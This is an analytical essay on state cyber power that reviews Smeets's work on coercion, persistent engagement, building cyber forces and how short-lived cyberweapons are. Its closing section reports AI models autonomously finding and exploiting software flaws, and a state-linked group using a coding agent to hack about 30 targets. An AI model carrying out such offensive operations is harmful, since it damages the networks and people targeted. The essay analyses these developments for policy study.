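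In 2014 Chinese hackers stole almost 22 million records on current and former US government employees, including security background checks. Harknett and Smeets suggest that China could combine these with data stolen from a health insurer, an airline and a hotel chain. Each theft is ordinary espionage on a large scale, but the combined data could show who works for the US government, who might be open to blackmail and where these people travel.

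Critics reply that stealing information is easier than using it. Jon Lindsay doubts that China's compartmentalized bureaucracy can turn stolen designs into innovation, and Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons are too complex to copy easily. Harknett and Smeets answer that even a partial gain matters. After the theft of data on the F-35, an American stealth fighter, China apparently learned how to make its own fighter harder to detect from the front. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, also had to rewrite software and redesign antennas, which would have been a loss to the United States even if China had learned nothing.

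This is a good argument that campaigns can shift power, but Harknett and Smeets don't measure how much any campaign has shifted it. They quote an analyst who attributes China's progress in stealth technology partly to theft and partly to legal access to world markets and heavy state investment, but nobody has worked out how much theft contributed.

A British police operation gives some evidence that linked operations can weaken an opponent without demanding anything of it. In the volume edited by MacColl and colleagues, Monica Kello and Harknett describe how the National Crime Agency disrupted the systems of the ransomware gang LockBit, made the gang harder to run, and publicized the results to erode trust among its members. But a criminal gang depends on trust between people who may never have met, so an army or a ministry would probably be harder to break up this way.

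### What this does to the four functions

Coercion and defence both concern an opponent's behaviour, but a state that steals aircraft designs benefits even if the victim never notices the theft or changes its policy. Art's functions don't cover this gain, and broadening defence to include it would make the term almost meaningless.

Smeets and Lin asked in 2018 how cyber capabilities might change the role of military power, and the omission is reasonable for that question. It matters more for explaining why states build these capabilities, because a government may want them mainly for theft and quiet sabotage and consider deterrence or prestige a bonus.

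The two lists can also describe the same operation. Rovner treats Stuxnet as sabotage within an intelligence contest, and in Art's terms it was preventive defence. The two descriptions are compatible because Rovner's concerns the method and Art's the purpose.

Smeets's co-authored works are harder to reconcile on coercion. In 2018 Smeets and Lin found that cyber capabilities had value in compellence. Two years later Harknett and Smeets agreed with sceptics that cyber operations "do not serve well as coercive instruments". Both statements can be true if compellence works only under rare conditions, and Smeets had listed some demanding ones. But the later article makes coercion look like a minor use of these capabilities.

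### Lin and Smeets on persistent engagement

US Cyber Command was already moving in this direction. In March 2018 it published a twelve-page "vision" proposing to contest opponents continuously, mostly below the level of armed conflict, an approach now known as persistent engagement. A few weeks before the CyCon conference, Lin and Smeets (2018) reviewed the document in *What Is Absent From the U.S. Cyber Command 'Vision'* in terms of ends, ways and means, the usual parts of a strategy.

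Cyber Command's goal was "strategic advantage", but Lin and Smeets complain that it did not explain what this meant or what it would cost. They point out that if it meant more power relative to rivals, it would not necessarily make the United States more secure. Some supporters expected matters to get worse before they got better, but Cyber Command gave no timetable and no reason to expect the improvement, and its document does not contain the word "escalation".

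Cyber Command's approach was to seize the initiative and disrupt opponents' freedom of action. Lin and Smeets understand why it wanted to move on from years of inconclusive talk about cyber deterrence. They still think it was wrong to leave deterrence out, because the United States needs some way to discourage unlikely but very harmful attacks.

Smeets and Lin found the means of Cyber Command's strategy the least clear part. Persistence could mean a very defensive strategy or a very aggressive one, just as Muhammad Ali won fights both by dodging until his opponent was tired and by punching until his opponent fell over. But Ali fought his 61 professional matches one at a time, while Cyber Command proposed to take on a growing number of opponents at once without saying which it would prioritise.

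Some of these complaints still apply. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told Congress in April 2026 that gaining strategic advantage in cyberspace was one of her three priorities. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026), she describes this as denying opponents freedom of movement and being willing to project power. That description gives no way to tell when the United States has enough advantage. Setting priorities has not become easier either. That September, she said the Pentagon was receiving far more requests for cyber operations than its forces could fulfil, as Otto (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber chief*.

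### Four possible outcomes

Smeets and Lin then wrote a chapter for *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* on the possible results of the new US strategy. They previewed it in CISAC's *An outcome-based analysis of US cyber strategy of persistence and defense forward*, which sorts these results by whether the United States becomes more or less powerful and whether cyberspace becomes more or less stable.

| | More stable cyberspace | Less stable cyberspace |
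|---|---|---|
| **More powerful United States** | Opponents find it harder to operate, and do not escalate because they fear a conventional response. | Opponents that are losing ground turn to louder and more disruptive attacks to get attention. |
| **Less powerful United States** | The preview names this outcome but gives no path to it. | The United States takes on too many opponents at once and overextends itself. |

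The path to a stronger United States in a less stable cyberspace is the most interesting, because the strategy's success itself causes the instability. Smeets and Lin compare this with the Islamic State's eagerness to organize attacks abroad as it lost territory in Iraq and Syria. They leave one outcome blank, but one could imagine a path to it in which an overextended United States withdraws from the contest and its rivals calm down because they have got what they wanted.

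Smeets and Lin doubt that opponents would first become more aggressive and then give up, since opponents usually adapt. They acknowledge that they pay too little attention to the risks of the United States not changing course. This matters because a strategy can make cyberspace less stable and still be better than the alternative.

### The defenders' reply and the record since

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who helped develop the theory behind persistent engagement, answered a later article by Smeets. In *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’* (2019), they argue that states have tacitly agreed to compete hard in cyberspace while avoiding anything equivalent to an armed attack. Rivals learn the limits by acting and reacting to each other. North Korea, for example, steals money online and the United States tries to stop it, but both seem to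 avoid tampering with the integrity of a currency, which could damage the whole financial system.

They accept one of Smeets's objections, that a state successful enough to begin undermining a rival's core power might provoke the rival to war or the threat of it. They conclude that the stronger side should hold back before that happens. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow while seeking superiority, and Cyber Command had titled its vision "Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority".

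In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), Jason Healey and Jack Snyder similarly argue that limited competition can be stable if neither side wants to dominate, but American leaders now often say that they do. Each side also tends to regard its own operations as acceptable and the other's as treachery, so responding to each other is as likely to worsen the dispute as to clarify the rules. They find no obvious reduction in hostile activity and no stability after eight years of persistent engagement. One of the steepest drops they know of came earlier, when the Obama administration put sustained political pressure on China over the theft of intellectual property.

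Officials' accounts partly support them. Sutton describes China as undeterred. The head of Cyber Command says in his *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that Chinese hackers are still trying to burrow into American infrastructure so that they can attack it in a crisis. However, the worst fears about escalation have not come true. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, found that cyber operations had so far been neither escalatory nor particularly decisive, though it warned that the Trump administration's more aggressive policies increased the risk of escalation.

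Healey and Snyder make a strong case against the promise that persistent engagement would stabilize cyberspace, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that it has limited American losses. As Rovner notes, the internet has kept growing, so the number of serious attacks could rise even if they became a smaller share of all activity. Nextgov reports that Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25% more than the year before, but we can't tell from that figure what its opponents would have done without those missions.

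## What a state must build before it can pursue these purposes

In his 2018 article, Smeets assumed a state that already had "a well-resourced military cyber command", and he acknowledged that this underplays the obstacles to building one. He dropped the assumption in his book *No Shortcuts* (2022), where he argues that most states with a cyber command are a long way from having a useful one. A government that wants to compel a rival or blind its radars first needs people who can do it.

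### Many commands, few operations

Smeets (2022) reports in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, an essay based on the book, that by 2022 more than 40 states had publicly set up some sort of military cyber command and at least a dozen more planned to. Jake Sepich, reviewing the book in American University's *Book Review*, writes that Smeets found only seven states that had carried out disruptive or damaging operations: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, North Korea, Iran and Israel. The abstract of another review, Nakayama's *No shortcuts* (2023), gives five examples of active states and omits the United Kingdom and Israel.

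The true number may be higher. Smeets discusses the problem in *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview apparently from early 2025. Much of the best evidence on state hacking comes from security companies, which mostly see their own clients' networks. Western companies have mainly Western clients, so they are less likely to see hacking by Western governments, which mostly target networks outside the West. A company that does discover an operation by its own government may also prefer not to publish it.

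The small number of active states doesn't prove that the others are incapable. In the Chatham House study, Skingsley cites the same finding from Smeets as a sign that these capabilities may be less useful than people assumed. If she is right, some governments could attack but see no point in it. Smeets acknowledges that this and legal limits may play a part, but his main explanation is that building a force is hard.

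Smeets sorts states by their resources and by how tightly law and policy restrict them, a scheme that Peter Pijpers, a Dutch colonel, explains in *No Shortcuts* (Militaire Spectator, 2023). Russia is a "loose cannon", with ample resources and few restrictions. North Korea is a "troublemaker", with few resources and few restrictions. The United States was a "gentle giant" until 2018, with ample resources but tight restrictions. The Netherlands and many other European countries are "paper tigers", with few resources and tight restrictions.

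According to Pijpers, Smeets concludes that gentle giants and paper tigers cannot achieve strategic effects. This seems too strong for gentle giants. The United States was still a gentle giant when it sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, unless the resulting delay of about a year is too short to count as a strategic effect.

### The five elements of a cyber force

Smeets says a cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organization. He considers people the most important, and besides hackers he lists linguists, analysts who know the target country, strategists, staff who select targets, and "an army of lawyers". When US Cyber Command planned an operation against the Islamic State's use of the internet in 2016, legal experts helped write the checklist and the authorization process.

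A state with money can hire these people but can't easily train or keep them. Some militaries have believed a six-week course is enough to train an operator, while others have concluded it takes at least a year. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Smeets says many of the best hackers learned partly by playing around when they were young, which is hard to turn into a curriculum. People also forget, so a unit that carried out a difficult operation may not be able to repeat it ten years later, even if nobody has left.

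An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software or hardware. Smeets calls exploits perhaps the least important element, although public debate concentrates on undiscovered flaws, or zero-days. Known flaws remain useful because manufacturers and users are slow to fix them. Manufacturers take 150 days on average to fix flaws in industrial control systems, and their customers can take much longer to install the fix. Rob Joyce, who led the National Security Agency's hacking unit, said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days.

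Tools are the supporting programs an operator needs to use an exploit. A state can buy or copy many of them, but it still has to test them to learn what they will do inside somebody else's network.

Infrastructure includes the servers a force uses to direct an operation, which it often abandons afterwards, and the facilities where it prepares. Russian hackers spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure for their campaign against people involved in the 2016 US election. Preparation can cost far more. A cyber range is a simulated network for training and testing. According to Smeets, many European ranges cost a few million, whereas the US Army is investing about a billion. He thinks this difference strongly indicates what a force can do, because a cheap range reproduces a real network only in a very limited way. Before using Stuxnet, the United States and Israel built a replica of part of the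 Iranian plant with centrifuges that had belonged to Libya.

Organization covers who may do what, when, and with whose information. Militaries like routine because it makes behaviour predictable and helps keep it lawful. Hackers succeed by doing the unexpected, so a command that imposes too much routine may lose the creativity it recruited them for.

A shortage of one element can make the others useless, as the Dutch Defence Cyber Command shows. The command, founded in 2015, has a cyber range, and Smeets thinks its budget of at most €25 million a year should be enough to hire skilled staff. But it is not allowed to gather intelligence on foreign networks in peacetime, so it cannot prepare for the wartime operations that are its main task. Its staff have little to practise on and good reason to leave. The command hoped for 150 civilian reservists but had 30 by late 2018. Smeets says in the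 interview that the Netherlands has never deployed it independently.

Smeets thinks it makes sense for an ally to supply a missing capability only if both states agree on how to use it and the recipient cannot turn it against the giver. He thinks it is usually better to help the recipient develop its own people. Sepich objects that some software is common in an opponent's country and rare elsewhere, so sharing an exploit for it would be less risky for the giver. The Russian attack known as NotPetya, for example, started from an accounting program that was widely used in Ukraine. Sepich is right about the lower risk, but NotPetya then spread around the world and did billions of dollars in damage, some of it in Russia.

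### Paying for capabilities that expire

A force with all five elements must keep replacing the cyberweapons it builds. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in both degree and kind because their ability to do harm is so temporary. How long one lasts depends on the flaw it exploits, the access it needs, the damage it is meant to do, and the characteristics of the attacker and defender, such as how quickly the defender repairs its systems.

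Suppose a force wants ten usable options at all times. If each lasts two years on average, the force has to replace five a year. If opponents improve their defences and the average falls to six months, it has to replace 20 a year. An air force also has to maintain its jets, but it replaces them far less often.

Smeets concludes that cyber programmes need a different funding structure from conventional weapons programmes. He also concludes that the short life of cyber capabilities benefits great powers, presumably because a large state can afford to keep replacing them, while a small one may pay for a single good capability that expires before it is used. Smeets suggests that this short life may also help explain why states use cyberweapons so much less than espionage tools.

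A state can avoid some of this cost by lowering its standards. In the first phase of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia used many simple data-wiping programs that Smeets compares to throwaway goods. Its hackers wrote one quickly, used it and wrote another. This works for an attacker that is content to cause disruption and doesn't much mind where. Victims also learn from attacks. Pijpers recounts Smeets's argument that Ukraine's defences were later so strong partly because Russian attacks after 2014 had shown it how its opponent worked.

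### Joining intelligence and military units

If a command cannot prepare alone, it can share people and access with the intelligence services. Before writing the book, Smeets had studied what states gain and risk by integrating their intelligence and military cyber units. He expected three gains:

- **Interaction:** an attack depends on earlier reconnaissance, and it goes more smoothly if the people who found the way in work with those who will use it.
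- **Knowledge transfer:** Dutch intelligence employees have said that even login details are often of little use without an unwritten understanding of the target.
- **Resource allocation:** two units no longer duplicate each other's missions, which matters when skilled people are scarce.

He also saw three risks, including mission creep, where a force takes on tasks beyond those it was founded for, and higher overall costs in the long run. Costs would presumably rise because when spies and soldiers share a tool, both lose it if a victim discovers it.

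The third risk is a sharper security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Rivals may see an integrated force as more threatening and break into its networks to get early warning, which alarms the first state. Smeets judged that the gains outweigh the risks, but warned that states ignoring the risks could end up in needless cycles of provocation.

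Sepich doubts that the dilemma works this way in cyberspace. A frightened state can buy guns that work against any enemy, but it has to tailor a cyber capability to a particular target, so it may be unable to respond in kind. He adds, convincingly, that large states have little reason to worry when a small one reorganizes. His argument about tailoring is weaker, because the response Smeets fears is an intrusion to gather information, and more states can do that than can carry out a tailored attack.

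The Dutch government chose partial integration, with joint mission teams that combine staff from the command and the intelligence services. The teams work under intelligence law in peacetime and under the head of the armed forces when deployed. Smeets considers them more promising than exercises or reservists. Britain went further with its National Cyber Force, which gives military and intelligence staff missions every day. Smeets takes this as a sign that Britain has thought the problem through, since people with daily work improve and have a reason to stay.

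### How organization shapes purpose

The structure a government chooses also affects which purposes it pursues. The British force can interfere with a terrorist's phone or disrupt online fraud, as Skingsley describes in the Chatham House study. People who do this every week get good at disruption below armed conflict, and ministers who need that kind of disruption will probably think of them first. A command that is allowed to act only in wartime can't take part in competition below armed conflict, even if such competition is part of its government's strategy.

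The Dutch command shows which purposes such a force may still be able to serve. In 2011 the defence ministry had to cut €635 million but still funded cyber operations. Smeets suggests that a fairly small investment let the government present its forces as modern during years of austerity. The 2018 Dutch strategy gave deterrence a larger role. One of its main authors wanted a cyber equivalent of the military parades on Red Square and the Champs-Élysées, which sounds a lot like swaggering. A government can announce such a purpose without giving the command more to do.

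### A reversible attack and a simple one

Smeets says untargeted operations, where the attacker doesn't care much about timing or exact effect, are quite easy. He compares them to smashing the window of a parked car on a dark, quiet street and taking a handbag. It is much harder to take the handbag from a particular car at two in the afternoon while somebody is driving it.

Sepich reports a similar distinction in the book. In "tools-based" targeting, a state strikes wherever its existing tools work, while in "target-based" operations it chooses the target first and then builds what it needs. The two make very different demands on a force. Reversible coercion, as in the imagined case of the customs records held until a strait reopens, is clearly target-based.

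| | Disrupting whatever is vulnerable | Holding one chosen system and later restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | A few hackers with modest training | Also experts on the target, linguists, lawyers and strategists |
| **Exploits** | Anything that works somewhere | Something that works on this system when the dispute comes |
| **Tools** | Disposable and barely tested | Tested for restoring the system as well as disrupting it |
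| **Infrastructure** | Enough for one attack | A realistic copy to rehearse on, and reliable control for weeks |
| **Organization** | Permission, or indifference | Intelligence support, approval for the timing, and a link to the diplomats |

Disruption and coercion also differ in their chances of success. Suppose a disruptive attacker has a 20% chance against each of ten possible victims. If the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of hitting at least one. A coercive force has one target and must get in, stay unnoticed, act on time, keep control, make its demand understood and undo the harm. If it has a 90% chance at each of these six steps, it has a 53% chance of succeeding overall. So a state that has built just enough to disrupt things needs different abilities to coerce, and it can't get them by adding more hackers of the same kind.

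### What Smeets expects from AI

In the book, according to Sepich, Smeets favoured introducing new AI techniques slowly. In the interview with Hear This Idea, he called himself "ambivalent" about where AI will lead and said he might not know enough to judge all the risks. He expected attackers and defenders to use it at every stage of an operation. He worried most that criminals can now use AI to quickly understand stolen data, even in a language they don't speak, and so put more pressure on their victims. The same ability could make stolen data more useful to spies.

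Smeets said his view would change if AI could do the work of a mid-level engineer, since a system that writes code for a software company can also write malware for a cyber command. It would also change if cyber commands used such systems frequently, which he said would make cyber operations qualitatively different. He is still co-director of Virtual Routes, a research organization whose series *The role of AI in global politics and security* (2026) includes autonomous cyber operations.

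AI has advanced most visibly in developing exploits. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Claude Mythos, a model announced by the AI company Anthropic in April 2026 that autonomously found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This makes exploits, which were scarce, much more plentiful, though Smeets considered them the least important of the things a state must build.

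Finding such flaws also takes skilled people, so the advance affects staffing too. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the British government estimates that AI cyber capabilities double every four months, and Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. A small state may soon be able to rent or download some of the technical skill it could not recruit. That is a serious problem for Smeets's claim that talent is the main bottleneck, at least for technical staff. The claim is less affected for the lawyers and strategists on his list, whose job is partly to take responsibility for decisions.

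AI agents can already both write tools and run them. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 targets in 2025. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, concluded by 2020 that AI could in theory help at each step of an offensive operation. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, he says that conclusion is "far more robust" now.

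AI probably makes infrastructure more valuable. Smeets expected the largest gains in states with good facilities for testing and retesting, and a system that can produce many attack programs needs somewhere to try them. Defenders also use AI. AI agents helped the AI company Hugging Face detect intruders almost instantly, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. If such fast detection becomes normal, a force will lose its access and tools even sooner and will have to use part of what AI saves it to replace them.

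Organization has changed least. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the United States promises to adopt AI agents quickly for both defence and disruption, which could lead to the frequent military use that Smeets described. But Carnegie Endowment researchers (2026) warn that identity, authorship and accountability become much harder to trace when machines act at scale for a few people. This will be a bigger problem for governments that require a lawyer's approval for each operation.

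AI therefore seems likely to help Smeets's troublemakers more than his paper tigers. North Korea lacks resources, which AI can partly supply. The Dutch command lacks permission to practise, and only the Dutch government and parliament can grant it.
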